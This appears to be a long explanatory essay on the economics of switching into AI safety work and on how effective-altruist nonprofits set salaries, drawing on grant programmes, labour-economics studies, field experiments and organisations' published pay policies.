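Coefficient Giving lists Alexandra Souly as a past recipient of its career transition funding, which allowed Souly to leave a software engineering job in cloud automation at Microsoft and study for a master's degree. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, also pays for full-time moves. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, applicants don't have to show that they couldn't move without the money, but they should explain what it would change, such as letting them start sooner or work full time.

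Smaller grants are quicker to get. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* program offers up to $20,000, which can cover living costs, and gives decisions in about five days. It has awarded $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, an average of about $3,200. That is about five days of the engineer's pay, so most of these grants are probably more useful for testing an idea in spare time than for replacing a salary.

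MacKinlay also argues that somebody who doesn't get a transition grant should be slower to resign, because a funder that sees many candidates knows more about the competition than any one of them does. This is sensible as long as funders judge people well, but they could misread an unfamiliar career just as an employer could. One interviewee in the 2026 study who had made the move successfully still found career transition grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

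### Whether the field gains from more attempts

So far the engineer has put the full value of the job's work at $160,000 a year. MacKinlay argues that this usually overstates the engineer's contribution, because the employer would otherwise have hired the next-best candidate. The engineer adds only the difference in value between their work and that candidate's.

The size of that difference depends on how much applicants vary. If the best are only somewhat better than the rest, the difference is small, and a high earner who gives to charity will often do more good by staying in their current job and donating. If a few are many times better, finding one of them could justify many failed attempts by others. MacKinlay's model produces very different results in these two cases, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

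Too many people may try to enter the field, even when talent varies enormously. When applicants stop donating during a search, the causes they used to support lose money, but applicants have little reason to count that loss when deciding on one more application. In one version of the model, the best number of applicants for the field is about 11,600, but about 178,000 people would find it worthwhile to apply. The inputs are invented, so the exact numbers mean little. It is more plausible that more people apply than is best for the field, especially when advisers encourage people to apply without knowing how many succeed.

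The model handles one reader's case badly. The reader donates only to animal welfare but might be better suited to working on AI safety. Moving would take money from one cause and add labour to another, and the reader would have to weigh the lost donations against the added work. MacKinlay agreed that measuring everything in dollars of donations had left this question out of the model.

### After a failed attempt

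The model includes only the cost of a failed search, but people can also gain something from one. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a first-hand account by a former software developer who left the field after about five years, burnt out and worried about AI. Scholarships helped pay for a Canadian master's degree in international affairs, and a government internship followed. The former developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organizations connected with the *International AI Safety Report*, but stopped about a year after the internship ended, without having had a single interview.

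People in the field had called the author "super-qualified", which suggests that encouragement from people who aren't hiring is weak evidence of someone's chances of being hired. Even so, the author doesn't expect to regret the attempt, having learned about policy and been good at something again after years of feeling merely adequate as a developer.

In the model, benefits like these reduce the cost of trying. If the invented engineer valued six months of study at $60,000 regardless of the outcome, perhaps because it would lead to a better-paid machine-learning job, the break-even chance would fall to 1 percent, as it did with the grant. But people don't always use what they learn. A web developer who resigned in 2017 to study machine learning had no offer from a safety organization after a year, was by then too burnt out to interview for other machine-learning jobs, and went back to web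 development.

Some people stop applying for jobs but stay in the field. Five of the professionals in the interview study had focused on building something of their own, and three more were exploring the idea. Some registered organizations, and others started consultancies or paid services. They no longer have to wait for an employer to hire them, but they still live on their savings until a funder or customer pays them.

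## Why people accept lower pay, and whether low pay selects the committed

Some people who have an offer and can afford a pay cut accept less because they like the work enough to give up income for it, as they might for a shorter commute. Others think of the pay they give up as a gift to the employer's cause. Others may accept less to convince an employer or donor that they are committed. The same person can have all three motives, but each leads to different predictions.

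Someone who accepts lower pay because they enjoy the work would accept it as readily from a rich charity as from a poor one, but would want more money from an employer with a duller mission. Someone who means the lost pay as a gift to the charity would ask for full pay once the charity had more money than it could use. If low pay works as a signal of commitment, uncommitted people must be more likely to refuse it, so raising salaries should bring in less committed staff.

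### Lower pay as a price

A compensating differential is the pay that workers give up for job features they value, or the extra pay they receive for features they dislike. Robert Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), gives the example of two identical copywriting jobs, one for a harmful product and one for a charity. If both paid the same, too many people would apply to the charity and too few to the other employer, which would have to pay more. When Frank asked Cornell students to choose between writing ads for the American Cancer Society and for Camel cigarettes, nearly nine in ten preferred the cancer society. On average, they wanted about $24,000 more a year to write the Camel ads instead.

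People give up nothing by answering a survey, so Frank also looked at what Cornell graduates earned. Those at for-profit companies made about 59 percent more than those at nonprofits, after allowing for differences such as courses and grades. Women more often chose morally satisfying jobs, but men who chose them took the same pay penalty.

Experiments with real job offers have had similar results. Vanessa Burbano told some workers in online labour markets about an employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, those workers bid 44 percent less for the same job, according to Columbia Business School. But they were freelancers bidding for a short task, so they risked much less than a lawyer changing careers.

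A more basic problem with comparing different people's pay is that nonprofit staff might not have earned the average commercial salary. Suppose a public-interest lawyer earns $90,000 and private lawyers with the same degree and experience average $180,000. The lawyer appears to give up $90,000. But if private firms would have offered this lawyer only $110,000, perhaps because the lawyer is bad at winning clients, the lawyer actually gives up $20,000.

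Burton Weisbrod (1980), in *Wage Differentials Between the Private For-Profit and Non-Profit Sectors*, compared public-interest lawyers with similar private ones and concluded that they gave up about 20 percent of their potential earnings. But John Goddeeris (1988), in *Compensating Differentials and Self-selection*, estimated lawyers' earnings and their choice of sector together, to allow for the possibility that those with the least to gain from private practice were the most likely to leave it. His analysis cast doubt on whether public-interest lawyers gave up much at all. Such corrections are delicate, though. A similar one applied to American business economists' salaries in 1998 produced an estimate that for-profit economists earned almost 150 percent more than nonprofit ones.

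Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the competing job offers that individual biologists received at the end of their postdoctoral posts. Offers from employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research were roughly a quarter lower than other offers to the same person. The discount didn't show up without this within-person comparison. The best scientists may get higher offers from everyone and also be more likely to work where they can publish, which would hide any pay they give up for that freedom.

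This is probably the best evidence that highly trained people accept lower pay for work they like, although the sample was small and the biologists gave up pay for scientific freedom, not for a chance to help others. Many researchers considering AI safety work want both. A professor might accept a lower salary from a nonprofit that publishes its findings than from a company that keeps them secret, even if the two jobs did equal good.

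The pay people give up to work at a nonprofit also varies by occupation. Laura Leete (2001) used American census data and found no overall gap between nonprofit and for-profit wages after controlling for detailed occupation and industry. Shicun Cui (2019), in *Commercialism and Pay in the Nonprofit Sector*, notes that earlier studies found lower pay for nonprofit lawyers but higher pay for nonprofit daycare workers. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) studied Californian employers and found that nonprofits paid lower wages and that the gap widened with skill. The widening gap is consistent with the much flatter pay scales at safety nonprofits, and it suggests that averages for the whole charity sector understate how much pay senior people give up.

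Education may partly explain why people accept lower pay. In *Values and Inequality*, Letian Zhang (2022) hypothesizes that college graduates will give up more pay for social impact than other workers will, which would let employers with a social mission offer graduates less.

However, an employer can't pay each employee the lowest salary that person would accept. If a nonprofit needs ten engineers, its salary has to satisfy the tenth most willing candidate, and the other nine would have accepted less. Growth therefore tends to raise pay, because the next hire usually values the mission a little less or has a better alternative.

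### Lower pay as a gift

In *Passing Up Pay*, Jeff Kaufman (2022) argues that turning down salary can be more efficient than earning and donating it. Kaufman, a programmer, had recently left a well-paid job for directly useful work, and the family gave away half its income. If two employers were willing to pay the couple $300,000 in total, donating half would leave $99,000 after tax. The couple could live equally well on combined pay of $130,000 with no donations, and $33,000 less would go in tax.

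The saving is smaller for one person at 2026 federal tax rates. The table compares earning a $150,000 salary with earning $300,000 and giving half of it to charity in cash. The figures are for a single person with no other deductions in a state that doesn't tax wages.

| | Take $150,000 | Take $300,000 and give half |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $150,000 |
| Federal income tax | $24,734 | $28,958 |
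| Employee's payroll taxes | $11,475 | $16,689 |
| **Left to live on** | **$113,791** | **$104,353** |
| Employer's payroll taxes | $11,475 | $15,789 |
| **Total tax** | **$47,684** | **$61,436** |

The donor has $9,438 less to live on, and the employer pays $4,314 more in payroll tax. Most of the difference arises because donations don't reduce payroll taxes. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, employees and employers each pay 6.2 percent on wages up to $184,500, plus 1.45 percent for Medicare on all wages. Single employees also pay 0.9 percent on wages above $200,000, according to the IRS's *Questions and answers for the Additional Medicare Tax*.

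Income tax accounts for the other $4,224. To deduct the gift, the donor must give up the $16,100 standard deduction. Since the start of 2026, the donor also can't deduct the first $1,500 of giving, which is 0.5 percent of income (The Tax Adviser's *Planning for new charitable contribution limits*). A homeowner whose mortgage interest and property tax already exceed the standard deduction would pay only about $360 in extra income tax.

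On a salary of about $136,200, this person would be as well off as they would be after earning $300,000 and donating half. The employer would save about $169,200, so turning down pay produces about $19,200 more for charity than donating $150,000. The Kaufmans saved more because they also paid state tax and because their income was split between two people. Each could stay below the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax, while one person earning the same total would be well above it.

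This assumes that the employer would have paid $300,000. If it would have refused to go above $200,000, someone who takes $150,000 has given it $50,000 in salary, not $150,000. If $150,000 was the whole budget for the post, they have given it nothing. Kaufman raises this objection and adds that a charity might be willing to pay the higher salary in the first year but not in the fifth, and nobody notices the change because nobody is asking for the money. The best evidence of a gift is that the employer made a firm offer at the higher salary and the employee declined part of it.

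Counting the gap between commercial and nonprofit pay as a donation has the same problem. When the invented engineer leaves a $460,000 job for a $230,000 one, the old employer keeps the $460,000. The nonprofit has received something like a $230,000 gift only if it or a donor would have paid the full $460,000 for this engineer. That is unlikely if someone nearly as good was available for $230,000.

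Some effective altruists want charity evaluators to count these gifts, because leaving them out makes organizations that underpay look more cost-effective than they are. Suppose a small charity spends $400,000 a year, including $35,000 for each of two founders who could earn $90,000 elsewhere. Its work uses $510,000 of resources, so donors who look only at spending will think it 28 percent more cost-effective than it is. An otherwise identical charity that paid its founders $90,000 each would look worse. Adding the missing $110,000 to the first charity's costs would correct this, and the charity could credit that amount to the founders.

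Turning down pay has some drawbacks that donating doesn't. The money can go only to the employer, even if another charity would use it better. A mortgage lender will count only the reduced salary. Kaufman also points out that an employer can pressure staff into accepting lower pay much more easily than into making donations. If a large funder covers whatever the charity can't raise, the savings may go to that funder's next grant. One person stopped taking reduced pay at a well-funded effective-altruist organization for this reason.

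*Consider Earning Less*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who expect dangerous AI soon might accept lower pay so that more people could work on alignment. If five employees earning $230,000 each took a 20% pay cut, they would free up enough money to hire a sixth. This helps only if the employer can find a sixth person to hire. METR said in the summer of 2026 that it could raise money more easily than it could find staff, so a pay cut there would probably achieve less than the same cut at a nonprofit turning away good candidates for lack of funds.

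Kaufman later requested a pay cut of $15,000, or 10 percent. *Voluntary Salary Reduction* explains that the family had become slightly richer in the two years since Kaufman left Google, despite donating half of a reduced income. One motive for the cut was efficiency. Another, closer to signaling, was that Kaufman was asking other people to fund the work and liked the idea of sharing the cost. Kaufman still didn't want such cuts to become a norm. People who move from a $400,000 job to a $200,000 one have already given up half their pay, and might not move at all if colleagues expected them to give up more.

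### Lower pay as a signal

Some donors put more trust in charity staff who could clearly earn more elsewhere, because those staff have less reason to exaggerate what their charity achieves. One such donor gives this factor only about 2 percent of the weight when choosing where to give. That seems sensible, because even someone making a large sacrifice can be wrong about whether their work is useful.

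James Ozden made a broader argument in 2022, that high salaries could change who works at effective-altruist organizations. It has five steps.

1. Higher salaries attract additional applicants for whom altruism matters less.
2. Strongly altruistic people would accept moderate salaries anyway, so an employer that pays moderately loses few of them.
3. Interviews can't reliably tell a candidate who is seven out of ten for altruism from one who is eight out of ten, so the less altruistic applicants will get some of the jobs.
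4. In a small organization, nearly everyone makes decisions that affect its direction. A researcher chooses which questions to study, and an operations manager helps choose the staff.
5. People tend to hire others like themselves, so a small loss of commitment can grow over the years.

Ozden called the argument quite speculative and based it largely on experience, including two people who nearly drove some of the best staff out of a ten-person team, and activist groups whose members worked for less than the minimum wage because they believed in the cause. Ozden was worried about salaries above $150,000, or above 120 percent of the market rate, and had no objection to $80,000. The two thresholds can conflict for senior specialists. METR's minimum research salary of $285,548 is nearly twice the first, but only 62 percent of what the invented engineer earns.

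Stefan Schubert replied that commitment and willingness to take low pay are different things. Some people who would choose research questions very carefully won't accept a low salary, while many people in the wider charity world accept one without caring much about effective altruism. Schubert cited research led by Lucius Caviola that measured two traits in the general population. "Expansive altruism" is willingness to give up resources for others, including distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus" is willingness to choose whichever way of helping works best. The two traits had a correlation of only about 0.24.

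To see what that means for hiring, suppose an employer could perfectly identify the more altruistic half of the population. If altruism and effectiveness-focus both follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of that half would also be above average in effectiveness-focus, compared with 50 percent of people picked at random. Selecting through low pay would do worse, since willingness to accept it is only a rough measure of altruism.

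Another researcher questioned how much the correlation can prove. A figure of 0.24 is respectable in personality psychology, and the team had chosen its survey questions partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have pushed the correlation up or down. A related measure of altruism had a correlation of 0.39 with effectiveness-focus, which would raise the 58 percent to 63 percent. Ozden accepted that the original argument had treated the two traits as one, but still thought willingness to accept lower pay was useful evidence because it is harder to fake than interview answers, which applicants can learn.

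The second step of Ozden's argument looks weaker for mid-career people. A commenter on *Remuneration in Effective Altruism* who was "basically dedicated" to maximizing their impact could still see reasons to choose another job if the pay were far below $150,000. Others described committed people who support children, ageing parents or a spouse who can't work. These people may turn down a low salary because of financial constraints, while a rich applicant with no dependants can accept it without caring much about the mission. Ozden wanted employers to make exceptions for people with dependants, but setting pay by family circumstances is legally risky in many places.

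### Experiments with pay and career prospects

To test whether better rewards attract less public-spirited applicants, economists have advertised the same kind of job differently in different places. The best-known experiments were in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) worked with a Mexican government programme hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. They randomly assigned recruitment sites to offer either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs, and who scored no lower on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. People offered the higher wage were also more likely to accept the job. The main weakness is that applicants filled in the questionnaire while applying for the job, so they had good reason to sound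 public-spirited.

Erika Deserranno (2019) got a different result in Uganda, where the charity BRAC was recruiting village health promoters. Because the job was new and its earnings were uncertain, Deserranno could vary how much applicants expected to earn by giving villages different information about likely pay. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the post. But people also took them as a sign that the job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated people, who turned out to stay longer and perform better, were less likely to apply.

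Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee (2020) varied the career prospects advertised for a new health job in Zambia while keeping the salary the same. Recruitment posters emphasized either promotion or service to the community. The career posters attracted less altruistic applicants on average, but the difference appeared only among less talented applicants. They also attracted additional top applicants who were more talented and just as altruistic, and these were the people who got hired. They did better work than the recruits from the service posters, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 percent relative to the areas those recruits served.

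The researchers in Zambia explain this by the other jobs open to talented people. Someone with good prospects elsewhere who still applies to be a rural health worker probably cares about the work. Offering better career prospects attracts more such people, and an employer that hires the most talented applicants doesn't lose altruism. Hiring at random from the larger pool might well have produced less altruistic staff.

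This also helps explain why the results in Uganda were different. BRAC had trouble filling some posts, so it had less choice among applicants, and each committed person who didn't apply was a loss. Ugandan applicants also knew little about the new job and used its pay to guess what it involved. In Mexico, people were applying for a government post with a fixed salary, so they probably had less to guess about. The way the researchers measured motivation may matter too, since only those in Uganda could check their measure against later performance.

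None of these jobs is much like senior AI safety work. An employer can count a health worker's household visits, but it may take years to learn whether a researcher chose the right questions. The most relevant lesson is probably that an employer with many candidates and several rounds of tests can offer more money and still be selective. The special-projects post, with 670 applicants, resembles the Zambian case in this respect. METR's technical jobs are harder to fill, so METR would have less room to screen out people who came for the money.

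The Ugandan result might matter most for nonprofits that applicants don't know. A machine-learning researcher has probably heard of METR and won't judge its mission by its salaries. A banker who has never heard of a new safety nonprofit might take a $500,000 salary to mean it's another technology company, but might also take an $80,000 salary to mean the job is junior.

The Zambian reasoning about alternatives applies more strongly to senior specialists, whose alternatives pay far more. Suppose people accept a job when its salary plus the yearly dollar value they place on its mission is at least what they could earn elsewhere. An engineer who could earn $460,000 values the mission at $200,000, and an operations manager who could earn $120,000 values it at $10,000. At a salary of $230,000, the manager accepts and the engineer refuses, even though the engineer values the mission twenty times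 as much. The engineer would accept only at $260,000 or more.

In this case higher pay makes the staff more committed on average. It would make them less committed if most of the people it attracted were engineers with $250,000 jobs and no interest in the mission. Which group is larger depends on the occupation and the salary. At METR's current pay, most experienced engineers from large technology companies would still take a cut, so their applications are some evidence of commitment. For a professor or a charity manager, the same salary may be a large raise, so METR would need another way to find out why they want the job.

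## How much effective-altruist nonprofits should pay

A salary norm is a shared expectation or written rule about how much a nonprofit should pay its staff. Effective-altruist organizations have tried norms under which the same experienced engineer would earn anywhere from $10,000 to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Some of these organizations work on global poverty or animal welfare, but they share many donors and applicants with AI safety nonprofits, and the arguments about pay are mostly the same.

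### How pay rose

In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's first organizations, offered starting salaries of £15,000, just under £3,000 more than a full-time worker earned in a year on the British minimum wage. About a dozen people worked in the basement of an estate agent's office and ate baguettes and hummus for lunch every day. At the start, the organization could pay its staff only because William MacAskill, a co-founder, had lent it all his savings, £7,000.

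By the spring of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away nearly all of it. The FTX Future Fund hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill now argued that frugality mattered less than it had in the movement's early basement office, and that saving staff time mattered more.

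FTX collapsed that November, and the Future Fund collapsed with it. By July 2023, promising projects couldn't find money and some charity staff faced redundancy. Elliot Davies, who urged people in the movement to consider earning less, thought salaries had largely stayed where they were because pay is "sticky", meaning that employers find it much easier to raise than to cut.

By early 2026 many people expected more funding than ever, much of it from AI companies and their staff. *Preparing for a Flush Future* predicts that some causes will soon receive far more than they did when the whole movement gave about $1 billion a year. Even AIM, a charity incubator known for extreme frugality, raised its pay in mid-2026, although it mainly cited hiring problems and staff finances.

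### Five pay rules

The forum post *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, about rising pay, drew a reply that lists eight possible bases for a salary, including the employee's needs, the market rate and the value of the work. Its writer guesses that these could produce salaries from $40,000 to $400,000. Organizations and individuals in the movement have tried at least five rules for setting pay.

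The most austere standard was world average income. In 2017 the charity founder Joey Savoie and his wife divided the world's output by its population and each took the result, about $10,000 a year, as pay. Savoie's budget came to $806 a month, including $220 for rent. The couple lived in Vancouver with a roommate and had no car, children, student debt or health costs. At $10,000 per person, a family of four would have $40,000 a year, less than a third of the fixed costs of the Washington State family in the earlier example.

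Critics replied that a charity leader's time can be worth far more than the money saved. Savoie had tested this by hiring a personal assistant and tracking working hours, and had found little benefit. But Savoie admitted that the world average was mainly a reference point. The real test was whether the couple could live on the money without their work suffering, which depends on the person.

AIM, which Savoie co-founded as Charity Entrepreneurship, now bases pay on need. Its steps are:

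1. Each employee fills in a private budget, which AIM never sees.
2. The employee asks for one figure and describes the main circumstances behind it, such as children, debt or poor health.
3. AIM accepts the figure if it fits the policy and AIM can afford it. It doesn't negotiate or question anyone's lifestyle.
4. Employees can ask again every April, or when their circumstances change.

AIM's salary range in London is £40,000 to £90,000. For other cities, AIM adjusts pay by half the difference in living costs, so in a city 20 percent cheaper than London, a £60,000 salary becomes £54,000. Seniority, performance and market pay don't affect salaries. Before the change, full-time staff earned between about £42,000 and £55,000.

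AIM employees asked for salaries well below the maximum, although some outsiders had told AIM that everyone would ask for it. The average salary rose by only about £10,000. This is encouraging, but these employees had already accepted AIM's old salaries, so they may be unusually frugal or have unusually low costs.

Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum and a conference campus, pays a fixed share of what each person could earn in industry. In 2021 it set the share at 70 percent and expected salaries to start at $150,000. Someone who could earn $450,000 would get $315,000. To estimate industry pay, Lightcone has used people's previous salaries, firm job offers, and the opinions of outsiders with industry experience. In early 2026 Lightcone still used 70 percent but capped salaries at around $300,000 to $400,000, because it couldn't pay 70 percent of the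 $5 million packages at some AI companies. Depending on where in that range the cap falls, it limits pay for people who could earn more than about $430,000 to $570,000 in industry.

A rule like this has to specify whether industry pay includes shares. The hypothetical engineer from the earlier sections would get $322,000 if shares count and $154,000 if only base salary does. Lightcone's $450,000 example probably refers to total compensation, since even Google's highest base salary for software engineers was $340,000. The rule can also produce very different salaries for the same work. A philosopher whose best outside job pays $120,000 would get $84,000, even if they ran the same project as the engineer.

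Other organizations start from the job instead of the person. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities, wants its staff to be able to make that donation comfortably. Giving What We Can's *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* (2023) sets out a formula:

1. Set the starting salary for a junior associate at the average income in Oxford.
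2. Add 10 percent for each promotion.
3. Adjust half of this base salary for local living costs.
4. Add £500 for each relevant year of earlier experience and £1,000 for each year at Giving What We Can, up to £10,000 in all.
5. Add a bonus for a few skills, such as software engineering, that companies pay very well for.

Under Giving What We Can's salary calculator, someone four promotions above junior associate would have a base salary of £58,564 if average income in Oxford were £40,000. Fifteen years of relevant experience would add only £7,500, bringing the total to £66,064 before any skills bonus. Doubling the base salary takes eight promotions. Giving What We Can was still publishing the calculator in 2026, so applicants can estimate their pay before they apply.

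Matching the market is the most conventional rule, but the employer has to decide which market. GiveWell, which finds and funds effective global health charities, hired a consultant to compare its chief executive's pay with pay elsewhere. According to GiveWell's *2025 CEO Compensation Review* (2025), the consultant started with 97 organizations, kept the 65 with public tax filings and acceptable reputations, picked the 23 most similar to GiveWell in finances and operations, and adjusted their 2023 figures for inflation. The chief executive's base salary of $433,800 was near the middle of the group, but total pay of $473,063 was at the 26th percentile because GiveWell doesn't contribute to staff pensions.

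The result depended largely on the choice of peers. The same base salary was at the 61st percentile among nonprofits but the 14th among grantmaking foundations. The consultant had hoped to choose peers based on a link between chief executives' pay and the size of their organizations, but found no clear trend and used judgement instead. None of the 23 peers was an ordinary company, so market pay measured this way can still be far below what a candidate could earn in finance or technology.

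The next table applies each rule to the invented engineer, who earns $460,000 in total compensation. It uses an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Rule | Engineer's pay | Pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| World average income | about $10,000 | 98% |
| Giving What We Can's formula, as in the example, before any skills bonus | about $86,000 | 81% |
| AIM's London maximum, for someone with high needs | $117,000 | 75% |
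| 70 percent of industry pay, with a $300,000 cap | $300,000 | 35% |
| 70 percent of industry pay, with a $400,000 cap | $322,000 | 30% |
| Full match with the old employer | $460,000 | none |

### Shortages and wage ceilings

The argument for higher pay at effective-altruist nonprofits is that candidates differ in the lowest salary they would accept, so a pay ceiling excludes everyone whose minimum is above it. Experienced people tend to have higher minimums because they have better-paid alternatives and more people to support. A low ceiling should therefore leave an employer with plenty of junior applicants and few senior ones.

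In 2018, leaders of the effective altruism movement said they were short of people with experience in government, policy, AI, operations and management, while young applicants with excellent degrees struggled to get any job. Low pay was one possible cause. Another was that most effective altruists were young, so few people with 15 years' experience would have heard of the jobs.

At least three times in 18 months, AIM lost its preferred candidate over a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. Salary was also the most common reason promising people gave for turning AIM down when it approached them.

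Charities may be able to close the gap without paying full market rates. Suppose other charities pay $75,000 for a skill and companies pay $150,000. A charity that offers $100,000 would easily outbid the others and also attract some people who would give up $50,000 to do the work but not $75,000.

One objection to higher pay is that it won't attract better people, because the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic. But GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky found that some people who believed strongly in the mission still needed much more pay than others. The previous section covers other reasons to doubt that low pay identifies committed people.

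The cost of raising everybody else's pay is a more serious problem. In a 2017 survey of the movement's leaders, about a third worried that paying a new hire more would cause resentment unless existing staff got raises too. AIM has just over 20 staff, so raising everyone's salary by £5,000 to win one candidate would have cost it over £100,000 a year. Under its new policy, it can pay more to only the people who need it, which is cheaper as long as their colleagues accept the difference.

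### Using pay to steer people

Stefan Schubert argued in 2022 that effective altruists respond to money much as other people do, perhaps more than they admit. Schubert therefore wanted higher average pay and more variation in pay, with funders paying extra to draw people into the most valuable jobs.

Higher pay can be worthwhile even if few people respond to money. Suppose a donor thinks a research director's work is worth $2 million a year. Raising the salary from $200,000 to $300,000 costs 5 percent of that value, so the raise is worthwhile if the new director does the job more than 5 percent better than the person the charity would otherwise have hired.

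The head of a small research charity wasn't convinced, and found it odd that very altruistic people would do less useful work unless a charity paid them a lot. They also pointed out that a job might do £1 million of good a year at a charity with a budget under £250,000, and the charity can't pay salaries out of the good it does. Schubert answered that funders could take the value of the work into account and give the charity a bigger budget.

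The critic also suspected that a charity with higher salaries would mostly attract good people from other charities. Schubert had only anecdotal evidence against this and had called for proper research. The effect probably depends on the job. Higher pay could bring in machine-learning engineers from technology companies, but it might mostly move specialists in running effective-altruist events from one charity to another.

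### Who can afford to apply

Low pay also excludes people who would like to do the work but have no savings, family money or well-paid partner. In AIM's April 2026 staff survey, 47 percent said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88 percent were saving less than they wanted for the long term. Staff also tended to feel uncomfortable asking for what they needed. AIM had heard that some founders of the charities it incubates, who had used its salaries as a guide to their own, were under serious financial strain.

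AIM's figures cover only people who took the job. They could understate the problem, because AIM can't survey the parents who saw the salary and didn't apply.

*Considerations on Compensation*, a software engineer's case for paying market rates, describes the same difficulty in San Francisco. Someone who already has children and a house near the office may not be able to afford them on a typical nonprofit salary. The writer adds that ordinary software work at a nonprofit may do little for a person's career, which could cost them more than the pay cut. If nonprofit work reduced the hypothetical engineer's later commercial pay by 10 percent for a decade, the loss would be $460,000, on top of the pay they gave up at the nonprofit. AI research jobs are an exception, because they can look as good to a later employer as a job at a technology company.

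One critic objects that most American nonprofit researchers can afford a pay cut, since they probably earn more than the median American and far more than most people in the world. Many can, and the earlier distinction between a preference and a financial constraint allows for this. But a salary that is high by world standards can still be too low to cover a grandparent's care in Seattle.

If access is the main concern, raising everyone's pay is expensive, because much of the money would go to people who would have come anyway. AIM's rule directs more of the money to people with high costs, though AIM had to get a legal review because the policy was so unusual. Even its £90,000 maximum might not be enough for a London lawyer with a large mortgage.

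### When charities bid against each other

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* makes the main economic argument for pay restraint. Each charity does more good if it hires the best people, so each has a reason to offer slightly higher salaries than the others. When they all do this, they pay much more in total for the same people.

Suppose charity A thinks a candidate's work is worth $500,000 a year and charity B thinks it is worth $400,000. The candidate has a commercial offer of $280,000 but would give up $130,000 to work for either charity, so they would accept $150,000. If the two charities bid against each other, B drops out at $400,000 and A hires the candidate for slightly more than that. Donors then pay about $250,000 a year more than necessary.

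Bidding does put the candidate in the job where their work is worth most. If both charities had agreed to pay $150,000, the candidate might have chosen B, and $100,000 of value would have been lost. But donors would have saved $250,000, so the agreement would have been better overall. This changes if the candidate gives most of the extra salary to good causes.

The result is very different when a company also wants to hire the candidate. The next table shows this case, with a higher commercial offer and everything else unchanged.

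| Commercial offer | Lowest charity salary the candidate would accept | Salary after bidding | Excess caused by charities bidding | If both charities pay only $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | $150,000 | about $400,000 | $250,000 | A charity hires the candidate |
| $460,000 | $330,000 | about $400,000 | $70,000 | The company hires the candidate |
| $560,000 | $430,000 | $430,000 | $0 | The company hires the candidate |

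In the last row, B never makes an acceptable offer. A pays $430,000 because of the company, and an agreement between the charities would only lose them the candidate. In the middle row, an agreement to pay $330,000 would save $70,000, but the charities would have to know the candidate's minimum.

The bidding argument is weak for experienced machine-learning researchers, because the competing employer is often a frontier lab or a large technology company. The original post's author agreed that the argument doesn't apply equally to technical safety researchers. It is stronger for people with skills that mainly effective-altruist organizations want, such as running the movement's student groups.

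Pay for operations jobs is harder to judge. The author pointed to an office manager's job at an effective-altruist centre in New York that paid $85,000 to $100,000, when the typical local salary was about $55,000. Another contributor replied that Google paid its office managers $85,000, that setting up a new office was harder than running an old one, and that the movement had been short of operations staff for over five years. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the right one depends on whether the applicants could have got the job at Google.

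Bidding can also make it harder for new charities to hire, because established ones have more money. Supporters of higher pay reply that the better-funded charity has usually persuaded donors that its work matters more, so a high salary is useful information for job seekers. But a badly managed charity might also offer a high salary after failing to hire for a year. One person in the discussion tended to avoid very well-paid jobs, reasoning that somebody else would be glad to take them.

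The post suggests that grantmakers or the charities themselves could set salaries with a common formula. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety replied that American courts would very likely treat an agreement between charities on salaries as automatically illegal. Their nonprofit status wouldn't protect them, nor would employing only a tiny share of all office managers. A funder that caps salaries as a condition of its grants might face less legal risk, but it would need to know the market for every job it funds.

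### What else the money could do

When a charity with a fixed budget pays higher salaries, it has less money for new projects. AIM's early charities started with grants of as little as $25,000 to $50,000, so an extra $50,000 a year spent on one employee's salary could instead have launched at least one more charity.

In July 2023, after FTX's money had gone, Davies argued that when a charity is about to make people redundant and nobody knows who will go, the staff might all prefer a smaller salary to the risk of losing their jobs. German workers have often accepted shorter hours and lower pay in recessions for this reason. Davies planned to drop to the minimum wage that October, but made an exception for people who would face hardship or become much less productive.

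Lightcone's 2025 budget shows that even large pay cuts may leave most of a shortfall in place. Lightcone had set aside $1.4 million for six core staff, including payroll costs, and expected a shortfall of $1.9 million. A reader suggested halving the staff's salaries, which would have saved about $700,000 a year, or 37 percent of the shortfall. But the staff already earned about 70 percent of their industry pay, so the cut would have left them with 35 percent. If two of the six had then gone back to industry, Lightcone would have had to hire replacements at the halved salary.

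The argument is weaker for a charity such as METR that lacks staff more than money.

### Grift and reputation

In spring 2022, as FTX's money was arriving, two essays listed on the EA Forum's *Remuneration & salaries* page warned about the movement's spending in general. George Rosenfeld thought free spending might harm the movement's public image and the quality of its thinking. Ben Kuhn thought grift was a bigger risk than either.

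Charities are vulnerable to grift (taking money for work of little value) because the people who pay for the work aren't the people it is supposed to help. A company that pays too much for a bad product loses customers, but a safety nonprofit's donors may not realize for years that its research is useless. Someone who wants a $300,000 salary for little effort can learn to talk about AI risk. *Considerations on Compensation* acknowledges that high salaries could attract people who only pretend to share the mission, but treats this as a problem for the hiring process to manage.

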